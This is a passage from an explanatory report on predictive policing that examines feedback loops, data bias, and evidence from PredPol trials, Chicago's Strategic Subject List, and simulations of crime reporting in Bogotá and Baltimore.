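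With crime rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights for reports and discoveries, p is 0.476 and κ is 0.105/0.005 = 21. District A's limiting share is 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%, while its correct share is 47.6%. The next table gives the limiting share for other weights and for a pair of districts that differ more.

| Weight of reports | A's patrol share, crime rates 10% and 11% | A's patrol share, crime rates 10% and 30% |
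|---|---|---|
| 0 (discoveries only) | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 17.7% |
| 100% (correct share) | 47.6% | 25.0% |

Even a few reports prevent complete runaway. When the districts are alike and reports make up half the data, the remaining error is negligible, at about one percentage point. When B has three times as much crime as A, A gets 17.7% of patrols instead of 25%, or about 30% too few. Ensign and colleagues point out that forecasts are most useful to police when crime rates differ, which is also when the loop does the most damage.

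With equal weights, the formula sends about 60% of patrols to the top area instead of 56.7% in one Oakland comparison, and about 66% instead of 61.0% in the other. These errors are modest, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols do not affect reporting. Ensign and colleagues suspect that these assumptions make the result look better than it would be in practice.

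They also ran the PredPol algorithm itself on the two pairs of areas, choosing each day's patrol at random in proportion to the predicted rates. The forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares, even when they added reported incidents.

In *FairSense*, She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar forecasting model on synthetic crimes to explore what makes such a loop stronger or weaker. They tested 105 combinations of assumptions about how many crimes police discover and how far from a hotspot their presence has an effect. On average, their measure of how unevenly hotspots fell across districts rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end. The discovery rate outside the hotspots mattered most. It accounted for 69% of the variation in the results, and the forecasts stayed fairer when police found more crime there.

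This supports keeping some patrols away from the predicted squares, though the fairer settings also led police to discover fewer crimes overall. It is weaker evidence that a loop will arise, because every combination assumed that police discover at least 80% of crimes around hotspots and at most 50% elsewhere. The simulation therefore started with the imbalance that drives the loop. She and her colleagues did not check the simulation against a real police force.

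### Discounting discoveries where patrols were likely

If an officer patrols district A on 90% of days and district B on the rest, discoveries in A will outnumber those in B by nine to one even if the districts have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose dropping each discovered incident from the training data with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol was sent to that district.

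Suppose that each day for 1,000 days, the officer has a 90% chance of going to A and a 10% chance of going to B, and finds a crime on a tenth of visits to either.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share of discoveries kept | 10% | 90% |
| Discoveries in the training data | 9 | 9 |

The corrected data show equal crime, as they should. More generally, if s is the chance of a patrol in A, discoveries from A enter the data at the rate s × a × (1 − s), and discoveries from B at the rate (1 − s) × b × s. Both rates contain the factor s(1 − s), so their ratio is a to b however patrols are divided between A and B.

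An alternative is to keep every discovery and divide each count by the chance of a patrol. In the example, 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both equal 100, and no data is lost, whereas the dropping rule discards 82 of the 100 discoveries. Statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it for surveys that sample some people more often than others.

The correction changes only the input data, so a police department could apply it without access to the forecasting software's code. In the Oakland tests, the corrected urn started from the same lopsided counts and moved to the right shares. With corrected inputs, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated noisily around the right shares.

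The correction removes only the effect of how often patrols visit. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers in A stop and search more people and so find twice as many drug offences per visit. The corrected data will still show twice as much crime in A as in B. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries per visit follow the true crime rate, and they call this one of their most crucial assumptions, but Oakland's drug records give reason to doubt it.

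Reweighting also requires every district to have some chance of a patrol, which is the overlap condition from the bail examples applied to places. In the urn model, the officer's destination is random, but PredPol's map always lists the 20 squares with the highest rates. If officers never entered the other squares, there would be no discoveries there to reweight. Real officers do enter them, so a department could estimate each square's chance of a patrol from its patrol logs, if the logs were good enough. It would also have to mark which incidents officers discovered and which residents reported, because the discount should apply only to discoveries.

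The model also holds crime rates fixed, although departments buy forecasts because they hope patrols will deter crime. If patrols in B prevented some offences, officers would have fewer to find, and the loop would weaken. The discount also can't correct for underreporting in places where victims rarely call the police, and Ensign and colleagues say their solution might fail if reports are skewed in this way.

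### Would burglary and theft records produce the same loop?

PredPol's developers object that the Oakland study ran their algorithm on the wrong kind of crime data. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, say that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, robbery and assault. The Los Angeles trials forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Sean Malinowski, a Los Angeles police officer who worked on the project, told Motherboard that PredPol left out arrests to prevent a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The company said it also left out drug offences.

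The distinction between crimes that residents report and crimes that police discover is sound. Brantingham's *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* lists four ways police learn of a crime: somebody reports it, an officer notices a sign such as a broken window, an officer sees it happen, or evidence turns up during something else, such as a traffic stop. Police usually learn of property crimes from public reports, but they usually discover drug use themselves. In the urn model, if the data contain only residents' reports and those reports are accurate, A gets its correct share wherever patrols go. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that reported crime might also create a feedback loop, but one that leads police towards places where citizens are asking for help.

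Lum replied that the Oakland data included incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and so were very similar to the data PredPol uses. But an officer can discover a drug offence without arresting anyone, so those incidents could still reflect where police patrolled. Lum's stronger reply is that some communities call the police less than others. Uneven reporting would make a forecast wrong, but would not by itself make the error grow. A department that switched from drug arrests to burglary reports could avoid the runaway feedback loop and still send its patrols to the wrong places.

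Brantingham argues that bias in property-crime records is likely to lead to too little policing. A prejudiced officer who meets a burglary victim may record the crime as vandalism or discourage a report, and the algorithm will then underestimate the risk there. To see how much this matters, Brantingham simulated 620 crimes at a single location and deleted between 2% and 20% of them at random. The estimated background rate fell steadily but mostly stayed within the range expected by chance. Adding false crimes had a noticeable effect sooner, at about 5%.

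This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an error too small to detect in one square does not average out if it affects every square in a neighbourhood. Brantingham also acknowledges that deleting crimes at random is unrealistic and that even a small bias could move a square ranked near the cutoff on or off the list.

Some departments did try to forecast crimes whose enforcement depends on police discretion. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Isaac and Lum say that police in Kent, England, used PredPol for nuisance crimes, and that Hamden, Connecticut, sought bids for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime. They also describe a federal forecasting contest with more than $1.2 million in prizes, in which the "street crime" category included drug offences. A team led by Mohler, one of PredPol's founders, was among the winners.

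The Markup (2021), a news organization, provided more direct evidence by analysing 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts that a reporter had found on an unsecured server. The forecasts were made for 38 American police departments and sheriff's offices between 2018 and early 2021. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences, along with many for drink-driving and traffic offences. Drug cases and traffic stops mostly begin when an officer goes looking for offences, so these forecasts had the kind of input that creates a feedback loop in the urn model. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary crimes.

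The loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts and record more crime as a result. The Markup obtained arrest records from 11 departments and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers logged responses to fewer than 2% of predictions, although the logs may be incomplete. Nearly all the other departments refused to release any record of where their officers went after receiving a forecast.

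## Los Angeles, Chicago and an unnamed jurisdiction: what happened when police used forecasts

The Oakland studies simulated patrols. Two later studies used records from police forces whose officers carried PredPol's maps on their shifts. One compared the software's maps with maps drawn by human analysts. The other compared places on the software's map with similar places that were no longer on it.

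### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) took part in a randomized trial. Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, as likely locations for burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random, and did not know whether it came from the algorithm or the analyst. They were told to spend spare time in the boxes.

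Mohler and colleagues, who ran the trial, found that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. With an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% under the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% under the analysts', but the difference could be due to chance.

Brantingham and colleagues later used arrest records from the trial to test whether the algorithm's maps led police to arrest more Black and Latino people. Across each division as a whole, the racial make-up of arrests hardly changed. In Southwest, Black people made up 66% of arrests on the analyst's days and 67% on the algorithm's. In North Hollywood, the figure was 15% on both. For the three divisions together, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time (p = 0.70).

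This test is not very sensitive. Only 4% to 8% of a division's arrests on the algorithm's days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely affect the division's totals. The next table covers only the boxes, with the North Hollywood counts scaled to equal numbers of days.

| | Analysts' boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests of Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Arrests of Latino people | 67 | 112 |
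| Arrests of white people | 20 | 32 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes, Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes, North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes, Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests of Black people rose somewhat more than arrests of white people, but the difference was not significant after accounting for differences between divisions (p = 0.40). There were so few arrests of white people that the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

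Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts. The algorithm's boxes contained more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. This explanation is reasonable, but the crime counts include every type of offence the department records, not just the burglaries and thefts that residents report. If an officer patrolling a box finds drugs on someone and arrests them, the records gain one crime and one arrest. Patrols could add many such records without raising the number of arrests per crime.

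Two of the paper's three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result. The trial's design is a more serious limitation, because officers had a map every day and the only difference was whether it came from an analyst or the algorithm. If both sent patrols to Black neighbourhoods more often than crime there warranted, the two sets of arrests would look alike. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

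### A change of inputs in an unnamed jurisdiction

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied how being marked on a police forecast map affects a place. The jurisdiction, which Jabri promised not to name, has more than a million residents, 15% to 20% of them Black. For each shift, its officers received a map with 24 PredPol boxes per district to patrol between calls.

Until 20 November 2019, the software chose the day shift's boxes using records of car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and calls about gunshots. On that date the inputs expanded to include residential and commercial burglary, which changed the map. The software kept calculating boxes from the old inputs, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare the boxes officers saw before the change with those they would have seen afterward if the inputs had stayed the same. The comparison adjusted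 for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and anything that affected a whole district at once.

Putting a box on the map reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. In a district with 24 boxes, that is one fewer crime about every two weeks. When Jabri included the eight boxes around each one, the reduction was 4.8, so there was no sign that crime had moved into them. The estimates are imprecise, and the true reduction inside the boxes could be anything from almost zero to about 6.

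Jabri then compared the change in arrests for each racial group with the number of arrests expected if the box had not been on the map. The figures below are for serious violence, again per 1,000 boxes per shift.

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected arrests, box only | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Change when the box was on the map | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Expected arrests, including surrounding boxes | 0.94 | 1.95 |
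| Change when the box was on the map | −0.64 | +0.47 |

Arrests of white people for serious violence fell by about 82% in the boxes, while arrests of Black people fell by 8%. The p-value for this disparity is 0.085, or 0.019 with the surrounding boxes included. The change in arrests of Black people is not distinguishable from zero with or without the surrounding boxes, so the gap widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. Jabri considers this consistent with officers enforcing the law more harshly against Black people inside the boxes. Patrols might also have deterred white offenders more, and these explanations can't be distinguished using arrest records alone.

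The traffic results are easier to interpret because officers have more choice about whom to stop. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose when a box was on the map, while the change for white people was not significant. The disparity had a p-value of 0.047. Jabri found no significant disparity for serious property crime. A few p-values just under 0.05 among several tests are moderate evidence at best, but the traffic result is what one would expect if extra patrols lead to extra stops.

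The jurisdiction kept no data on where officers went, so the study measures the effect of putting a box on the map. Residents or officers reported more gunshots in boxes on the map, which suggests that patrols did go there. The software used those calls as an input, so more of them would raise a box's future score and draw patrols back, as in the urn model from Oakland, while fewer thefts and assaults would lower the score. Whether feedback raises or lowers a box's score may therefore depend on which crimes a department includes in the software's inputs.

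### Why both studies can be right

Suppose that officers make 10 traffic arrests of Black drivers in an area when it is not boxed on a police map, and 15 when it is, whether an algorithm or an analyst drew the box. A trial like the one in Los Angeles would compare the 15 arrests under the algorithm with the 15 under the analyst and show no difference. Jabri's design would compare the 15 arrests with a box to the 10 without one. A trial can therefore show that an algorithm is no worse than an analyst even if both kinds of map widen racial disparities.

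Brantingham and colleagues combined arrests for every kind of offence, so a fall in one category could have hidden a rise in another. Jabri analysed violence, property crime and traffic separately, using 2.35 million observations, each covering one box during one shift. The Los Angeles forecasts covered only burglary and theft, but the police in Jabri's jurisdiction also used assaults and gunshot calls as inputs.

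The Los Angeles results are somewhat reassuring for a department that already uses analysts' maps and is considering switching to software. Jabri's results are more relevant to a department deciding whether to concentrate patrols in small boxes at all, since they suggest that doing so reduces serious crime but widens disparities in arrests.

### Where the leaked forecasts fell

The Markup matched 5.9 million leaked PredPol forecasts for 38 US jurisdictions to census areas that usually had between 600 and 3,000 residents. In 32 jurisdictions, the areas with the most forecasts had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the areas with the fewest forecasts had a larger share of white residents. Low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions. The correlation between the number of forecasts and an area's racial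 make-up was usually weak, but it varied a great deal between jurisdictions.

In Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol's software made 12,187 predictions over nearly two years for one area with 1,810 residents, or about 19 a day. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that Jacksonville had produced extra predictions by mistakenly setting up too many shifts. He also said the leaked files included test reports for departments that had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed forecasts made outside the dates when each department used PredPol. It kept the Jacksonville forecasts because the police there had received them.

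MacDonald's more important reply was that some areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup could not test this because it had no independent measure of crime, unlike the Oakland researchers, who could use a drug survey. Its analysis therefore shows where the forecasts would send patrols, but not whether the crime data were wrong.

The company's explanation does not settle that question either. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a 2012 federal report that found Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and better-off victims. If so, the software could send more patrols to the poorer of two neighbourhoods with equal crime, because its residents report more of it. On the drug forecasts in Piscataway, MacDonald said the company tells departments to leave out offences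 that depend on officers' discretion, but departments make their own decisions.

PredPol's founders had also seen a racial gap in patrols. According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of them estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers found a way to shrink the gap, but it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Whether that is a good reason depends on how much residents experience extra patrols as protection rather than as a burden.

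### The accuracy check in Plainfield

When The Markup first published its findings, it could not tell whether Plainfield's logs were incomplete or officers had mostly ignored the forecasts. Police officials later said the department had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, and that any visits to the boxes were coincidental. This made it possible to test the forecasts' accuracy, because patrols could hardly have prevented the predicted crimes.

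The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts, all for boxes that no officer visited, against crimes reported between 25 February and 18 December 2018. A forecast counted as correct if the predicted type of crime occurred in the box during the shift. The reporters used slightly larger boxes than the software did, which favoured the company by making a match more likely.

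| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a forecast | 20 | 8 |
| Success rate of forecasts | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The success rates were bound to be low because the software made so many forecasts and there were so few crimes. Some crimes matched more than one forecast. Even if the software had predicted all 139 robberies and assaults, with the same amount of overlap, only about 4% of its forecasts would have been correct.

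A more useful measure compares the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes with the area the boxes covered. Plainfield covers about six square miles. At any moment, the robbery and assault boxes covered roughly 2% of the city, and 14% of those crimes fell inside them. The burglary boxes covered about 3% of the city, and 7% of burglaries fell inside them. The Markup concluded that the software did only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

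A department needs forecasts that are better than what its officers already know. That is hard to achieve because crime clusters in the same places for years. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers there believed they could make similar predictions from experience. The Plainfield test did not compare the software with a simple map of past crimes, and it covered only reported crimes in one small city. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, did not respond to The Markup's findings.

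### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police used forecasts to pick out people. In 2012 they began working with the Illinois Institute of Technology on models to predict who would be involved in a shooting, and the results became known as the Strategic Subject List. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

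That version used arrest records from the previous five years to estimate a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It counted how many of the people arrested with that person later became homicide victims. It also counted victims one step further away, such as someone arrested with a friend of the person but never with the person. Recent links had more weight, and each additional link raised the score by more than the one before. Police staff reviewed the results and, on 26 March 2013, put 426 people on the list.

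Robert McDaniel, aged 22, was one of the first. In mid-2013, a group that included two uniformed officers and a neighbour working with the police came to his door, according to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021). Knight Science Journalism, a site that reviews science reporting, reports that a police commander told McDaniel his best friend had been killed and the same could happen to him. McDaniel had several arrests but only one minor conviction. If police had ever arrested the two friends together, the killing would have raised McDaniel's score even though he had done nothing violent.

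McDaniel was later shot twice. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* attributes the shootings to the programme, and describes his criminal history as marijuana possession and illegal gambling. One case cannot show whether the list generally endangered people. The RAND evaluation found no significant change in listed people's chances of being shot or killed, though it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

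The list did identify people at unusually high risk, but it missed nearly everyone who was killed.

| Group in March 2013 | People | Killed in the following year | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Arrested and linked to a victim, but not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrested, with no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | Almost 2 million | 85 | Less than 0.01% |

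Of the 405 people killed that year, 338 had no recorded link to an earlier victim, so the model had no basis for singling them out. They included 85 people without a criminal record, who could not have appeared in the data. Of the 426 people on the list, 423 were not killed.

Police commanders received little guidance on how to use the list. In more than two-thirds of the district presentations that the RAND researchers observed at management meetings, nobody mentioned it. To measure the list's effect, the researchers compared the people on it with others who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have a recorded encounter with police short of arrest. Tests with false starting dates showed that the fall in the city's homicides after the list appeared had begun months earlier.

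People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate is based on nine people from the list and five in the comparison group. The extra encounters with police did not explain the difference. Chicago police told the researchers that after a shooting, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* (Morris, 2016) reported that the list had served only to help target people for arrest. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the study found no significant difference in arrests overall.

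If police did look for suspects on the list, this could have corrupted the data used later. Later models predicted whether someone would be a victim or an offender in a shooting, and police records identify offenders mostly through arrests. Investigators who started with the list would be more likely to catch offenders who were on it and miss those who weren't. The model would then appear more accurate than it was. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. It would help to know how many of them were victims, since shooting victims enter the records whether or not police consult a list.

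### What the inspector general found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two of the models' six versions. By then, the models scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not a court had convicted them. In July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The inputs included people's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence and weapons, and how often they had been the victim of a shooting or assault. The fifth version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation, which the sixth dropped.

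Someone who had been shot but never arrested received no score. The police explained that they gave identification numbers to people they arrested, but not to victims. A person arrested for a minor driving offence could therefore have a score when a gunshot victim did not. These victims were a missing population, because the programme was supposed to find likely victims as well as likely offenders. The police could have reduced the gap by linking records of the same victim across incidents, though people with no arrest or victim record would still have been missing.

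The inspector general also criticized the use of arrests as proof of guilt. An arrest raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the charge or a court acquitted. People who received a police warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested again. The inspector general recommended that any future model treat arrests with and without convictions differently. This would remove some false accusations from the data, but convictions also depend on whom police arrest.

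Other faults had more to do with management. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old ones. One commander estimated that about 95% of scored people were gang members or associates, while 16.3% were confirmed members according to the data. Nobody evaluated the second to fifth versions of the model. Upturn (2017), a research and advocacy group, questioned whether the model did much more than rank younger people as riskier, and found no clear reason why police chose 250 as the threshold for closer attention.

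Chicago shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. The police department said the scores quickly went out of date and took a lot of time to maintain, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*.

### Where police forecasting stands in 2026

Many early users of PredPol had stopped using it before the company closed. Los Angeles ended its programme in April 2020. When The Markup contacted the 38 agencies in its 2021 analysis, 13 replied, and 11 of those said they no longer used the software. In September 2023, Wired reported that the company, by then called Geolitica, would shut down at the end of the year.

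SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers, took over some of its intellectual property and moved its customers to ResourceRouter, a patrol management product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code for predicting crime. But it had bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018, so forecasting software stayed on the market after PredPol ended. Chicago also kept its data centres, where police and analysts use surveillance video, gunshot alerts and other information to guide patrols.

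In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was collecting licence plate data from cameras around the country and using an algorithm to flag cars whose routes looked suspicious. Agents could pass a flagged car's details to local police, who sometimes stopped the driver for a minor traffic violation and searched the car. As with bail scores, the labels are selective, because only a search reveals whether a driver was smuggling anything. To find out whether drivers on flagged routes are more likely to be smuggling, the agency would need comparable evidence about cars the algorithm did not flag.

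## Bogotá and Baltimore: crimes that residents do not report

Ensign and colleagues showed that police can avoid a runaway feedback loop by forecasting from residents' reports instead of the incidents that officers discover. But those reports depend on victims' willingness to call the police. The share of crimes that victims report varies by district, so police records can rank districts incorrectly. If the share were the same everywhere, the ranking would still be correct.

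### Why some victims call the police and others do not

Victims and witnesses supply about 80% of the crime reports that police receive, and officers at the scene supply about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024). Police then decide whether to record each report as a crime, so some reported incidents are also missing from crime records.

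Researchers estimate how many crimes go unreported using victimisation surveys, which ask people what crimes they have suffered and whether they told the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites the American survey for 2018, in which victims had reported 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Older people, women and people with injuries are more likely to report. Some victims don't report because they fear reprisals, know the offender or think the police will consider the matter trivial.

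Moews (2025), in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, cites research finding that residents' willingness to report crime depends more on whether they think the police are just and legitimate than on whether they think the police are effective. Milwaukee residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, reported fewer crimes after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. People whom the police have approached before are also less likely to report a later crime, especially if they are Black or poor.

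The evidence on poverty is less consistent. Akpinar and colleagues cite research linking neighbourhood disadvantage to lower reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults. They also cite a study that found victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. A police department therefore can't safely guess a district's reporting rate from its wealth or racial make-up.

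### Bogotá: safer districts with more reports

The American survey covers about 95,000 households, but the government publishes reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and has published figures for each of the city's 19 urban districts. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of crime ranged from 5% to 18% across the districts, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

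The differences are large enough to put districts in the wrong order. The table assumes that each victim suffered one crime.

| District | Victims per 1,000 residents | Share who reported | Reports per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 |
| Usme | 90 | 33% | 30 |

Residents of Usme were half as likely to be victims of crime as residents of Usaquén, but the police received more reports per resident from Usme. A ranking based on reports would therefore show Usme as the more dangerous district.

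Forecasting software ranks squares on a map, so the effect of unreported crime on patrols also depends on population density. To measure this effect, Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) had described putting a PredPol-type model into use there.

1. They generated crimes with a process like PredPol's earthquake-based model.
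2. In each district, they randomly deleted crimes until the total matched its population and victimisation rate. The remaining crimes were the true ones.
3. They made a second dataset by keeping each true crime with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. In Usaquén, for example, they kept 13%.
4. They trained one forecasting model on all the true crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day for 189 days, each model picked the 50 squares, one kilometre wide, with the highest predicted crime. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

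The forecasting model closely resembled the process that had generated the crimes, so unreported crime must account for most of the difference between the two forecasts. The model trained on all crimes chose about the right number of squares in every district. The model trained only on reported crimes chose, on average, only 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy, or 3.3 squares too many each day.

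A square also needed much more crime to get onto the list in some districts than in others. In Kennedy, the least dangerous square on the list had an average of 0.27 true crimes a day. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where victims reported 15% of crimes, it had 0.73, or 2.7 times as many. (The simulated population was a fortieth of the real one, so only the ratio is meaningful.)

The errors did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest parts of Bogotá. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that its low reporting rate may partly reflect its larger share of burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider less serious. Kennedy is a working- and lower-class district. In a city where poorer residents reported a smaller share of crimes, the same error would give them less protection.

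The simulation did not include any effect of patrols on crime or reporting, so it shows a persistent error, not a growing one.

### Baltimore: forecasts against ordinary hot-spot policing

Police chose where to patrol long before they had forecasting software. In ordinary hot-spot policing, they map recent crimes and send officers to the densest clusters. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with PredPol's algorithm, using real crime records from Baltimore.

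The hot-spot method placed a smooth bump on the map at each recorded crime and added the bumps together, so that clusters formed peaks. One version used a month of records and another used a year. The simulation started on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each day, the method being tested assigned officers to neighbourhoods, and the simulation selected which of that day's real crimes the police would learn about. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a given crime there was 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 50% for one officer and 87.5% for three. In half of the tests, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The simulation added detected and reported crimes to the records used for the next day's assignments.

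The eight settings differed in the number of officers (40 or 400), whether the records included residents' reports, and the types of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults). PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven settings. In five, it had the smallest gap between the average shares of officers sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. In six, it had the smallest racial gap when the researchers compared each neighbourhood's share of officers with its share of crime.

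PredPol's advantage may not last. Its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month hot-spot map and three for the one-year map. Inequality also generally grew faster under PredPol, though the racial gap in the average share of officers usually grew fastest under the one-month map. By the last day, the one-year map detected the most crime in six of the eight settings. A department that tested PredPol for a few months might therefore choose it over a method that would do better later.

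The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were in the records. With only aggravated assaults, PredPol's algorithm increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, in most settings it shifted officers towards white neighbourhoods over time. Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly white, were among the places that most often got more than their share of officers. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations. Forecasts therefore do not always drift the way they did in Oakland.

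These comparisons treat Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, as Semsar and colleagues acknowledge. A method counts as fair if it matches patrols to recorded crime, even if the records miss half the crime in one neighbourhood. The simulation also uses a single reporting rate for the whole city, which rules out the kind of error found in Bogotá. Patrols in the simulation do not deter crime, although deterrence could slow the feedback. The simulation also assumes that three officers would detect seven in eight crimes in a neighbourhood, which is unrealistic and probably makes the feedback too strong. The study is better evidence of how the methods compare under the same assumptions than of what would happen in Baltimore.

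### Does the bias come from the data or the model?

Akpinar and colleagues attribute the errors to the data. When they replaced the PredPol-style model with a simple moving average of past crimes in each square, the errors were much the same. Both models forecast from past reports, so neither could account for crimes that victims did not report.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of model can create bias by itself. PredPol's algorithm assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely. To test the algorithm when this assumption is false, they simulated crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. Police recorded about 30% of crimes by default and a larger share in squares with high forecasts. After 48 simulated days, the squares had split into a heavily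 recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although the underlying crime rate was the same everywhere. Chance clusters of crimes had attracted patrols, and the extra crimes those patrols recorded kept the forecasts high.

Chapman and colleagues also ran the algorithm without the records that patrols generate. It then correctly treated the crimes as random, and no hot spots formed. Semsar and colleagues reply that this test changed only the data, so it counts against the claim that the model causes the hot spots. They are right about this test. To show that the model was the cause, Chapman and colleagues would have needed to try another model with the same patrols and see whether the hot spots disappeared.

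In the Baltimore simulation, the ordinary hot-spot maps also produced growing inequality in some settings, so a feedback loop does not require PredPol's assumption about repeat crimes. But the one-year map did so much less often, which means that the choice of model affects how readily a loop develops. In Bogotá, the reports were skewed before any model used them, and changing the model made little difference, so a department would need to correct the reports themselves.

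### Correcting for crimes that nobody reported

In their simulation, Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but the corrected model often put them in the wrong squares within a district.

Dividing the number of reports in each small area by the reporting rate doesn't recover the true number of crimes there, because the number of victims who report varies by chance. Suppose that every square in a district has ten crimes and each victim has a 13% chance of reporting. About a quarter of the squares will have no reports, so their corrected count will also be zero. About one in eight will have at least three reports, which the correction turns into 23 crimes or more. The corrected total for the district is about right, but the map shows hot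 spots where none exist.

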